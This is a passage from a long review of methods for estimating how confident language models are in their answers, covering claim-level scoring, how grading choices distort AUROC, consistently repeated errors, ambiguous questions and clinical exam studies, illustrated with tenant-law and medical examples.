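The result for answer consistency is encouraging because the questions were hard and the reasoning was long. But the confidence applies only to the final letter or number, and nobody graded the reasoning before it. In the tenant example, this would be like scoring the final "21 days" without checking the long explanation of deposit law that precedes it.

Müller and colleagues left out open-ended answers marked by a language model because they could not have separated calibration error from the marking model's mistakes. They also name three conditions that would make answer consistency a less reliable measure of confidence: errors that a model repeats, questions with several valid readings, and mistakes in deciding which answers mean the same thing. They found no sign that any of these was a systematic problem on their structured tasks, but all three seem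 much more likely when someone asks for medical or legal advice.

### Scoring every claim in a paragraph

Bouchard and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on real paragraphs. They had five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick) write 500 biographies and answer 400 questions about science and geography topics that all have long Wikipedia articles. For each prompt, each model wrote one answer to be scored and ten more for comparison.

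The table shows AUROC averaged over the five models, using the best version of each method for each model. The first four rows give results for scoring claims, and the last three give results for scoring sentences.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim compared with whole sampled answers | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Graph of claims and answers | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.63 | 0.57 |
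| Model's stated confidence in each claim | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Sentence compared with whole sampled answers | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Sentence compared with the most similar sentences | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Questions about each sentence | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Simply comparing a claim with whole answers was the best method, or within 0.01 of the best, for every model on both sets. It also needed few samples, since going from one to three raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07 and going beyond five added less than 0.01.

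Every method did worse on science and geography. On average, 72% of the models' claims were accurate in biographies and 71% in science and geography, so a shortage of errors does not explain the drop. The paper offers no firm explanation. Models may repeat their mistakes more consistently on well-documented subjects, but the researchers did not test this. An AUROC of 0.69 means that a false claim gets a higher score than a true one in about three out of ten pairs.

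The poor results for questions about claims seem to contradict Bakman and colleagues, who got their best results by asking questions, and Fan and colleagues, whose interrogation method beat the graphs. Bouchard and colleagues blame the small size of their claims, which makes it hard to write good questions, as with Katherine Ryan's profession. Questions about whole sentences worked better than questions about claims, which supports this explanation, since sentences are otherwise harder to score.

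Another difference that may matter as much is that Bouchard and colleagues' formula compares the fresh answers only with one another, never with the claim. If a biography says that someone was born in 1950 and the model then answers "1952" six times out of six, the claim gets a perfect score. The approach that worked for Bakman and colleagues would give the claim the maximum uncertainty, and Farquhar and colleagues' original procedure includes the claim when it groups the answers. So the result counts against one way of using questions, but I don't think it settles whether the whole idea works.

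### Calibration, filtering and what counts as a claim

Few of the scores could serve as probabilities. For the simple claim comparison on biographies, ECE was between 0.10 and 0.15, depending on the model. PageRank, one of the graph measures, divides a total of 1 among all the claims and answers in the graph, so every score is tiny. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, it ranked claims almost as well as the simple comparison (0.77 against 0.79), but its ECE was 0.71 because its scores were near zero and 72% of the claims were true.

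Ranking claims is enough to filter them, and filtering raised the accuracy of the same biographies from 72% to about 90%. An average batch of 100 claims has 72 true and 28 false. Dropping half leaves 45 true and 5 false, so the filter removes 23 false claims but also 27 true ones, more than a third of the true claims.

Averaging the claim scores also gave a fair estimate of a whole biography's accuracy. For the simple comparison, the average's correlation with the share of true claims was between 0.56 and 0.73. For semantic entropy applied to whole answers, the correlation was 0.31 to 0.47, which is weak but higher than its problems with grouping long texts would suggest. On science and geography, even the best method for each model reached only 0.37 to 0.62.

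When the researchers chose a cut-off for Llama's claims on one set and applied it to the other, F1 fell by at most 0.028. This seems to conflict with Bakman and colleagues' results on borrowed cut-offs, but it is weak evidence that a borrowed cut-off would help someone without labelled data. F1 combines the share of accepted claims that are true with the share of true claims accepted. About 73% of Llama's science and geography claims were true, so a system that accepted every claim would have had an F1 of about 0.85, and none of the tuned cut-offs did better. A cut-off that accepts nearly every claim transfers easily because it rejects so few, which also means it catches very few false claims.

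Before measuring how well the methods score claims, the study also discards subjective ones, on the grounds that nobody can definitively verify them. This is reasonable for biographies. In the tenant's reply, however, it would probably remove the claim about normal wear and tear, and the AUROC would cover only the remaining claims.

### How the marking changes the result

All these figures depend on the grading method. Bakman and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare short answers with reference answers. For long answers, they used SAFE, in which a language model checks claims with web searches. Bouchard and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each claim with the relevant Wikipedia article. Other studies count the words an answer shares with the reference.

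ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Suppose the reference is "21 days" and an answer counts as right if it scores at least 0.3, or at least 0.5 under a stricter threshold.

| Answer | ROUGE-L | Right at 0.3? | Right at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 1.00 | yes | yes |
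| 30 days | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| The landlord has 21 days after the tenant moves out | 0.33 | yes | no |

The wrong deadline passes both thresholds, and the correct sentence fails the stricter one because it is long.

Some confidence scores penalise length, most obviously the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks with every extra word. If the marking also treats long answers as wrong, such a score appears to detect errors when it is only measuring length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that shared biases of this kind distort AUROC systematically, whereas independent marking errors favour no method.

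One study measured the effect of answer length using eight confidence methods, seven ways of marking answers, four models and four sets of questions. Length correlated strongly with whole-answer probability (a rank correlation of about 0.9 in magnitude) and with marks from ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure (0.5 to 0.7, depending on the threshold), but not with marks from a language-model judge. Changing only the way of marking changed how the confidence methods ranked. Answer length alone, used as a confidence score, did respectably against real confidence methods under word-overlap marking but came last under a language-model judge.

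To find out which marking method to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.83 to 0.86 between pairs of people and 0.80 to 0.85 between people and the language-model judge. Agreement between people and ROUGE-L was about 0.46 with a threshold of 0.1 and zero with the widely used threshold of 0.5. The best threshold also differed between sets of questions, so no single threshold would have fixed the problem.

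A researcher could promote a particular method by choosing how answers are marked. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* by picking, for each method, the way of marking answers that most favoured it. Perplexity, a simple measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, was among the top three methods in 12.5% of tests when they averaged over several language-model judges, and in 44.4% when they chose the marking to favour it. Semantic entropy rose from 12.5% to 33.3%.

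Answer length was in the top three in 31% of their tests even under the averaged judges, which does not fit well with its last place in Santilli and colleagues' study. Long answers may really have been wrong more often on some of the question sets, or the judges may have a length bias of their own. The two papers don't establish which explanation is right.

### Judges that make mistakes

Language-model judges are better than word overlap, but they still make errors. If each label has a probability *p* of being wrong, regardless of the answer, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the measured AUROC becomes

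$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-2p)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + p$$

If right and wrong answers are equally common and 10% of labels are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.74. Random label errors pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5, so they hide differences between methods without creating false ones.

The choice of judge, the wording of its instructions and its random sampling all affect a method's measured performance. With a single judge, the standard deviation of that measurement could reach 0.04, and many of the improvements to semantic entropy described earlier were no larger than that. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating AUROC separately for several judges and averaging the results. They found that using four judges roughly halves the standard deviation.

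Bouchard and colleagues tested their judge, Gemini, by having GPT-4o mark a sample of claims again. The two models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims and 82% to 85% of sentences, and Gemini showed no sign of favouring its own answers. These results are reassuring for the comparison between methods, but less so for the fall from biographies to science and geography. If the biography labels were perfect, randomly wrong labels on about one in eight of the science and geography claims would be enough to produce that fall. Bouchard and colleagues do not report agreement separately for the two sets.

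Averaging over judges does not remove errors they share. Gemini and GPT-4o were given the same Wikipedia article, so both could reject a true claim that it omits. Language models may also tend to accept familiar-sounding statements, which are the ones that other models produce repeatedly. Agreement-based scores would then look better than they are, as length-based scores do under word overlap. I know of no measurement of this effect, but Santilli and colleagues warn that shared biases less obvious than length are likely and hard to find.

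### Long answers that a program can mark

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) presents SALT, a benchmark that needs no judges because each task has exactly one correct long answer. Its main tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of a Python program, working out which logical statements must be true, listing in order every animal mentioned in a passage, and rewriting a DNA sequence by swapping A with T and C with G. A program generates the tasks, can always produce new ones, and marks nearly 55,000 separate items by exact match.

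With labels this clean, Amit and colleagues could test how well confidence scores separate correct from incorrect claims within a single answer. A doctor reading one reply needs to know which of its claims are wrong. Most AUROC figures pool claims from many answers, so a method can score well by assigning high confidence to easy answers and low confidence to hard ones. Within single answers, AUROC for many of the 50 or more models tested fell between 0.45 and 0.7, so some did no better than guessing. Bouchard and colleagues appear to pool their claims, in which case their figures may also overstate how well the methods work within an answer.

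In SALT, confidence scores ranked whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, better than single items. Bouchard and colleagues found the opposite, with claims easier to rank than sentences. But the two studies used different scores. SALT's came from word probabilities and the model's own assessments, and its main comparison left out methods that compare sampled answers. SALT is therefore weak evidence about semantic entropy or the claim scorers, even if its labels are clean.

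SALT also shows that errors in an answer make later errors more likely. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, later items were right only about half the time. That could be because hard tasks produce more errors throughout, so the researchers changed letters in the part of a DNA task the model had already written and had it continue. Planted mistakes made later letters less accurate, even though each letter depends only on its counterpart in the input. This effect was larger than the improvement from corrections. Length had a separate effect, but nearly all of it appeared within the first 67 items. If the same happens in advice, a reply with one false claim is more likely to contain others.

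Models trained to reason step by step got far more items right than otherwise identical models without that training, but their confidence was a less reliable guide to which of their answers were still wrong. The paper reports this drop in AUROC as 23% in the main results but a median of about 5% in an appendix, so I would trust only the direction. The models with reasoning training were also better calibrated, but their higher accuracy fully explained that improvement.

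Exact marking makes SALT less realistic, because nobody asking for advice needs a reply that matches one text character by character. SALT has no paraphrases, optional details or harmless differences in order. Even exact marking involves a choice, and SALT compares items by position. If a model skips one letter of DNA, most of the letters after it can count as wrong even if the model copied them correctly. Allowing for such shifts raised scores, especially on the logic task, but Amit and colleagues kept the stricter rule because a correct value in the wrong place is often no use.

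Confidence methods ranked fairly similarly on SALT and on AIME, a mathematics competition, with a correlation of 0.68 for AUROC when SALT was scored by lines. The SALT rankings agreed only weakly with those on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that includes law and health. AIME and MMLU-Pro both have answer keys, so the best method may differ between subjects even when marking is reliable.

### Advice that has no reference text

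None of these benchmarks could mark all of the doctor's or the tenant's reply. A reference text would settle whether the 21-day limit is correct. The advice to enclose photographs might be marked wrong if the text mentioned only witness statements, and the claim about the sofa would probably be discarded as subjective. SALT could not include any of these three points, because each has many acceptable wordings.

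The results are still relevant to the checkable facts in such replies. They suggest starting with the simple method of comparing claims with about five sampled answers. They also suggest that this method will rank claims about as well as it did on science and geography, or worse, but not as well as it did on biographies. They do not support reusing a cut-off from someone else's work.

A clinic could find out how a method performs on its own questions by having doctors mark a sample. With 200 claims, 140 true and 60 false, a measured AUROC of 0.77 would have a margin of error of about 0.07, or more if errors cluster within answers. That sample would be large enough to distinguish the simple comparison from a method scoring 0.63, but far too small to choose between the simple comparison and the graphs. A tenants' advice service could do the same with lawyers, but if it asked them about the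 sofa, it would be testing the score against their opinion.

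## Experiments on repeated errors and questions with several acceptable answers

A method could reach an AUROC of 0.77 by detecting all errors moderately well, or by detecting one kind very well and another not at all. Methods that rely on agreement between samples should struggle when the model repeats the same wrong answer, and when it gives different answers that are all acceptable. Several experiments have deliberately created these situations.

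### Wrong answers that never change

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took a model's most probable answer to a question and sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. If the answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. This test is strict, since a wrong answer that the model gives 95% of the time would pass it only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). The errors that failed it therefore include some that the model repeats very often.

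They counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. For example, a small model might make 30 varying and 10 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a larger one 10 of each. The larger model is much more accurate, but sampling would miss half of its errors, compared with a quarter of the small model's.

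To compare how well detectors detect each kind of error, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model, one with only varying errors and the other with the same number of errors, all repeated. The table shows AUROC averaged over both subjects and four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal state, using answers already marked right or wrong.

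| Detector | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other subject | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Probe trained on the same subject | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Among the methods that needed no training, semantic entropy was the best on varying errors and the worst on repeated ones. This drop follows largely from its definition. If all the samples agree, the entropy is zero, and no correct answer can score lower, so semantic entropy can at best give a repeated error the same score as a correct answer. The other methods' results are more informative because their definitions don't force them to fail. They all did worse on repeated errors, including the probes, which suggests that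 repeated errors look more like knowledge than varying errors do, both inside the model and in its answers.

The second model in the table takes the question and the first model's answer as input, and a probe trained on the second model's internal state contributes to the score. This helps because models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. When Tan and colleagues tried several second models on the repeated errors of Qwen2.5-7B, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845 and a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best weighting left out the original model entirely. Part of the gain may therefore come from the second model's greater knowledge.

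All the probes need marked answers. A clinic without them could ask two unrelated models the doctor's question and compare their replies, but models trained on similar text can share a popular misconception.

### Confident errors after post-training

Companies build AI assistants by training a base model to predict text, then training it further (post-training) to follow instructions and write answers that people prefer. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

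The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each. The post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. Their total errors rose by only 14% to 24%, which cannot explain an increase of that size. Someone who trusted every answer scored above 0.95 would have been wrong about 3% to 4% of the time with the base models and 11% to 26% with the post-trained ones.

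Some of the increase in confident errors comes from the chat format. Huang and colleagues gave three of the post-trained models bare prompts, like those the base models had received. This eliminated 49% to 85% of the added errors, but the models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions. The researchers conclude that changes to the models' weights are mainly responsible, which is a stronger claim than their counts support.

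Huang and colleagues then sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error. In 68.4% of cases, the post-trained models kept giving the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the post-trained ones. The 0.51 looks too low to apply to errors in general. Tomov and colleagues evaluated semantic entropy on trivia questions, using a statistic similar to AUROC, and found 0.73 to 0.84 for three instruction-tuned models and 0.80 to 0.91 for their base versions. Huang and colleagues appear to have sampled only the confident errors, which would explain the difference.

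Five remedies applied at the time of answering, including warning the model in the prompt and asking it to correct itself, removed at most about 8% of confident errors when they also had to keep 97% of correct answers. Changing the training worked better. Preference training usually rewards a model for widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers without limit, and capping that gap reduced confident errors by up to 35% in one model. The study's models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for the largest models.

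### Answers that differ although all are right

Measuring the opposite failure, a false alarm, requires deciding how a model's answers should be distributed when several are right. Tomov and colleagues estimated this distribution for 468 questions from one existing collection and 2,553 from another by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's main words. An entailment model checked that each passage stated the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives a reference distribution of 35%, 36% and 29%.

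A good uncertainty score should be high when the model's distribution is far from the reference. The table shows the chance that each score ranks two questions correctly by this distance, where 0.5 is guessing. Each range covers six models, three base and three instruction-tuned. The ensemble score measures how much three different models disagree.

| Score | Trivia, one right answer | First collection | Second collection |
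|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Probe (small neural network) | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

One method, designed for questions with several answers, checks whether showing the model earlier answers changes its next one. It reached only 0.53 to 0.60 on the first collection. On questions where the reference was most spread out, many scores tended to indicate more confidence in the models' worse answers.

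The fire triangle example shows how entropy and mismatch can rank two models in opposite orders. A model that matches the reference exactly has an entropy of 1.09, close to the maximum for three answers, and a mismatch of zero. A model that says "heat" 98% of the time and each of the other two answers 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.11 and a mismatch of 1.91. The second model looks more certain by entropy, though it is much further from the reference.

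But the second model's answer is right every time, because the question asks for only one component of the fire triangle. The mismatch therefore does not measure the chance of a wrong answer. Similarly, Wikipedia may mention metformin more often than sulfonylureas, but that does not make metformin the better drug for the patient with the biopsy. The results show that these scores cannot be used to determine whether a model has the right spread of answers, which is harder than determining whether the answer a user sees is acceptable.

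Goloburda and colleagues tested the easier task with 539 sets of three related questions, which GPT-5 drafted and people checked. One version of each question had a single right answer. Another accepted any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third left out something essential, so nobody could answer it without asking what was meant. GPT-5 graded the answers of five models, and the researchers compared 16 methods of estimating confidence. The table gives the average prediction rejection ratio (0 is random, 1 is perfect). The third column covers a mixture of clear and unclear questions.

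| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and unclear | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Degree score | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

When several answers were right, semantic entropy's score fell by about a quarter but stayed well above random. This is much better than the near-random scores above, and probably more relevant to a doctor who only needs to know whether metformin is a reasonable choice. Stated confidence declined the most on average, though GPT-4.1's stated confidence remained competitive.

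The loss occurs because, as described earlier, equally good answers divide the probability among them. This raises the uncertainty even though none of the answers is wrong.

### Why an unclear question can look certain

Unclear questions distort the scores in the other direction. Suppose the tenant asks, "How long does my landlord have?" This could refer to returning the deposit, repairing the heating or giving notice. If the model treats it as a question about the deposit, it may answer "21 days" ten times out of ten. The entropy is then zero even if the tenant meant the heating, so the tenant gets no warning that the model answered a different question.

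When a question was unclear, the models tested by Goloburda and colleagues almost never asked for clarification. They picked one reading and answered it, and the uncertainty scores for these answers were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. Since GPT-5 graded any attempt to answer an unclear question as an error, the drop in the table reflects this false certainty. False certainty is more dangerous than the false alarm about metformin, which takes the doctor a minute to check.

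One remedy is to vary the question instead of the answer. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) describes a method in which a language model writes several clarified versions of the question and the target model answers each one. The disagreement between the answers measures how ambiguous the question is. This would work for the tenant's question if repairs and deposits have different deadlines.

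Answers can still hide a question's ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations* describes a model that has information about only one reading and gives the same answer, as an educated guess, for the others. Sometimes the correct answer is the same for different readings. One building may be the tallest in the world both by tip height and by highest occupied floor, but a follow-up question could still depend on which was meant. Answers can also exaggerate ambiguity, because rewording a clear question sometimes changes a model's reply.

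The paper's own method groups the clarified questions by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups, without generating any answers. It can also use a language model to estimate how likely each reading is. If someone asks whose face is on the ten-dollar bill, the American bill is a more likely reading than the Canadian or Australian one. On three test sets, the method detected ambiguous questions with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for methods that use answers, and it generated 4 to 26 times fewer tokens. An AUROC of 0.633 is still poor, and a system that relied on this method would ask many users to explain questions that were already clear.

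### Predicting ambiguity before predicting errors

A system might not need to resolve ambiguity if it could at least allow for it. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that high uncertainty went with high error rates on clear questions, but that error rates changed little with uncertainty on ambiguous ones. They therefore trained one error predictor for each type and a classifier to estimate *a*, the probability that a question is ambiguous. The combined prediction is

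$$\hat{c} = (1-a)\,E_{\text{clear}} + a\,E_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

where the *E*'s are the two predictors' outputs. In a variant of the method, the estimated ambiguity adjusts the output of a single predictor. With that variant, the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" went from a predicted error probability of 73.8% to almost zero. The game has 256 levels, but the difficulty stops rising after 21, so the model's answers differed for a good reason.

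The classifier was weak, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.73. It gave the Pac-Man question a 53% chance of being ambiguous and gave a question about the number of lines in a sonnet a 44% chance. Even so, with Qwen3-14B, the two-predictor version raised semantic entropy's prediction rejection ratio from 0.421 to 0.513 on a set with many ambiguous questions, and from 0.641 to 0.759 on trivia. The gains were only 0.016 and 0.008 when the predictor already used six uncertainty scores together.

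Oddly, the true ambiguity labels helped less than the classifier's guesses. On trivia questions, they raised semantic entropy's score only to 0.673. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that the classifier's probabilities carry more information than yes-or-no labels. The classifier may also have picked up other signs of error, since its inputs were not limited to semantic entropy. If so, only a small part of the improvement comes from recognising ambiguity.

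Their smallest test set contained yes-or-no questions on which the evidence conflicts, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. The marking accepted both answers, so every model scored 100% on these questions, and a predictor that could identify them could rank errors almost perfectly. Under the same marking, any statement about the sofa would count as correct. The error score would be excellent, but it would not help the tenant predict what a judge might decide.

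### Are these methods only clustering?

Chen and colleagues argue in their position paper that failures like these are inevitable because the methods are forms of clustering. Clustering sorts unlabelled items into groups by similarity, and one can measure how tight the groups are without knowing whether they mean anything. Semantic entropy groups answers explicitly, while the graph Laplacian does so implicitly, because its eigenvalues estimate the number of groups. They say P(True) tests whether an answer falls in a region of the model's internal space associated with high confidence. None of these methods uses information about the world outside the model, so they cannot distinguish false answers that the model gives consistently from true ones.

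The researchers see the same weakness here as in clustering, which also depends on settings that the data cannot justify. For example, at a temperature near zero, all the samples agree and the scores carry no information. The researchers also point to the low overlap between the questions that the three methods flagged as most uncertain. On lists of the most uncertain 30%, two methods shared 37% to 58% of their questions, somewhat more than the 30% expected by chance. This test used one model and one set of questions.

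The argument is convincing for the methods that compare samples but weaker for P(True). The evidence for P(True) is a plot in which answers with high and low scores occupy different regions of the model's internal space, but almost any score computed from that space would produce a similar plot. P(True) also reached 0.66 on the repeated errors in Tan and colleagues' experiment, so it can partly detect them. The low overlap also suggests that the methods detect different things, which weakens the claim that they are essentially the same. Chen and colleagues exempt token probabilities, ensembles of separately trained models, and classifiers trained on marked answers.

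They propose several remedies:

- Measure the share of errors a method catches when it may raise a false alarm on fewer than 0.1% of correct answers, and report results over a range of settings instead of the best one.
- Use the scores in conformal prediction, where a score that trusts wrong answers needs larger sets of candidate answers to reach the same guarantee.
- Train models to state their uncertainty.
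- Test methods first on code and mathematics, where a program can mark the answers, then check open-ended answers claim by claim against outside sources.

The first measure might not expose the repeated errors that worry them most, because a method could catch 40% of errors with almost no false alarms and still miss every repeated one. Reporting repeated errors separately, as Tan and colleagues did, is more direct. Checking claims against sources would catch these errors, but such verification replaces the uncertainty estimate rather than improving it. Chen and colleagues answer that a dosage is either safe or toxic and that a cited case either exists or doesn't. That reasoning applies to the 21-day limit, but not to the claim about the sofa, which no source can settle.

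### Two replies

Farquhar and colleagues intended semantic entropy to catch only arbitrary errors and excluded systematic mistakes from the start. The new evidence supports their claim that it works for this purpose. Tan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, which is better than most of the overall figures in the literature.

A reader doesn't know which kind of error an answer might contain, and a method's overall performance depends on the mix of repeated and varying errors. With the averages from the table, semantic entropy would score about 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were repeated, 0.67 if half were and 0.54 if four fifths were. If larger models mainly eliminate the varying errors, semantic entropy will score lower on each new generation, even though it still catches the errors it was designed to catch.

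The other reply is that a signal can be useful even if it misses some errors. Suppose a clinic's model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 contain a varying error and 100 a repeated one. A score flags 80 of the varying errors, none of the repeated ones and 80 correct answers. If staff check the 160 flagged answers and correct the mistakes, 120 errors remain instead of 200. Chen and colleagues object that the remaining errors are the most dangerous because they look the most reliable.

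Whether that objection succeeds depends on whether staff still skim the 840 answers without a flag. If they used to skim every answer and catch half of the errors, they missed 100. With the score, they miss 120 if they stop skimming the unflagged answers, which is worse than having no score, and 60 if they keep skimming them. The reply therefore holds only if staff use the score to decide which answers to check first and still skim the rest.

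### How often current models guess

Most of these experiments used small open models from 2024 and 2025. More recent evidence comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models independently. The test has factual questions in fields that include health and law, and models can decline to answer. It has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals.

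In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at its highest effort setting, compared with 92% for its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The September figure predates version 1.1 of the test, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so it is not strictly comparable with the Gemini figures.

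A model can be more accurate than others and still have a high hallucination rate. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 6%. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% on the same test.

These differences suggest that post-training doesn't necessarily make a model bluff, although Huang and colleagues found that pattern in smaller models. They don't show how many of the remaining wrong answers the model would repeat, because it answers each question only once in the test. If a model is guessing, its answer may change the next time, and sampling several answers would then reveal the guess. Every question also has a reference answer, so even a rate of 4% is little evidence of how a model handles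 an unclear request or a judgement on which experts differ.

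## Evidence from clinical questions

Most tests of confidence scores in medicine use exam questions, because these come with an answer key. The more closely the answers resemble advice a doctor or patient would read, the fewer tests there are and the less certain the marking is.

### Short answers to exam questions

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, used 1,670 questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. They rewrote the multiple-choice questions to require a short answer and had GPT-4o answer each one ten times. The questions came from a private database, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

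GPT-4o also marked the answers, counting one as correct if it and the exam's answer entailed each other. By this standard, GPT-4o got half of the questions right, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. Farquhar and colleagues found a slightly higher AUROC for semantic entropy, 0.79, on general questions.

The marking rule for ties probably favoured semantic entropy. The ten answers were grouped by meaning, and the marked answer came from the largest group. If two groups tied for largest, the answer counted as wrong. A question whose ten answers all differ in meaning therefore gets the highest possible entropy and is automatically marked wrong. Changing the definition of a correct answer did not significantly affect the AUROC, but the alternatives varied only how many answers in the largest group had to match the exam's.

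Three specialists then marked a random sample of 105 questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 against their marks, and perplexity had an AUROC of 0.57. Penny-Dimri and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's marking had understated how well semantic entropy works.

The specialists' marks are hard to reconcile, though. When all ten answers formed one group, the specialists accepted the group's meaning 90% of the time but accepted the lowest-perplexity answer, which came from that same group, only 57% of the time. When the answers formed three groups, they never accepted the largest group's meaning but accepted half of the lowest-perplexity answers. Under the instructions, a group's meaning had to match the exam's answer, whereas specialists could also mark a single answer as correct but different. If the exam's answer was metformin, a group of answers naming a sulfonylurea would be rejected.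 The 0.97 result needs a larger replication before a clinic relies on it.

The specialists also found that only 30% of questions had fully correct grouping, where each group had a single meaning and no two groups shared one. Semantic entropy seems to tolerate many grouping errors on short answers. For example, if a program splits ten equivalent answers into two groups and ten conflicting ones into six, the conflicting answers still get the higher score.

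AUROC fell from 0.88 for answers under 15 characters to 0.73 for those over 60, and accuracy fell from 88% to 36%. However, the paper reports no significant effect of length on AUROC, and the figure for short answers could plausibly lie between 0.74 and 1.00. Sixty characters is about ten words, so the study provides very little evidence about paragraph-length answers.

### Long replies marked by one letter

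In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested longer replies to questions that still had an answer key. They gave ten open models 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven specialties, such as cardiology and occupational therapy. The models wrote a full reply that included the letter of their chosen option.

Replies were graded on that letter alone, so a reply could choose the right drug, give the wrong dose in the explanation and still count as correct. Replies were also grouped by that letter to calculate semantic entropy, so ten replies that chose option C for ten different reasons had an entropy of zero.

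Semantic entropy did best overall, ahead of word probabilities and the models' stated confidence. But good ranking often did not come with good calibration. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had the best AUROC but was among the worst calibrated. It answered only about 51% of the obstetrics questions correctly, so a clinic that chose a model by AUROC alone could end up with one that is wrong about half the time. The scores also separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly on questions about procedures and operations, the hardest type.

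For two models that reason at length before answering, the researchers tried a score that takes less computation than semantic entropy because it needs only one reply per question. They counted the tokens (words and word pieces), the questions and the uses of "Wait" in the model's reasoning. A simple regression on these three counts performed nearly as well as semantic entropy, but it needed marked answers for 40% of the questions, which semantic entropy does not.

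They also used conformal prediction to build sets of options that should include the right answer 90% of the time. The table shows coverage, the share of sets that did include it, for the six most common specialties.

| Model | Overall coverage | Lowest coverage in a specialty | Options per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 83.3% | 1.08 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 86.2% | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 91.0% | 1.18 |

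Testoni and Calixto attribute Llama's shortfall to overconfidence. Its sets almost always contained a single option. They probably could not include an option that the model never chose in its 20 sampled replies, so an error repeated in all 20 would keep the right answer out of the set. The differences between specialties are less informative because each specialty had 145 questions, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points.

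*Mind the Gap* builds on an earlier study that tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on exam questions without answer options, published case reports and invented cases inspired by hospital patients. Two physicians marked each answer, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted any answer that was as correct and specific as the reference. The best agreement-based score for GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.79 on diagnosis and 0.71 on treatment, and nearly every method did better on diagnosis. A plausible reason is that a patient's symptoms usually have one main cause but several acceptable treatments.

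### The same exam without its options

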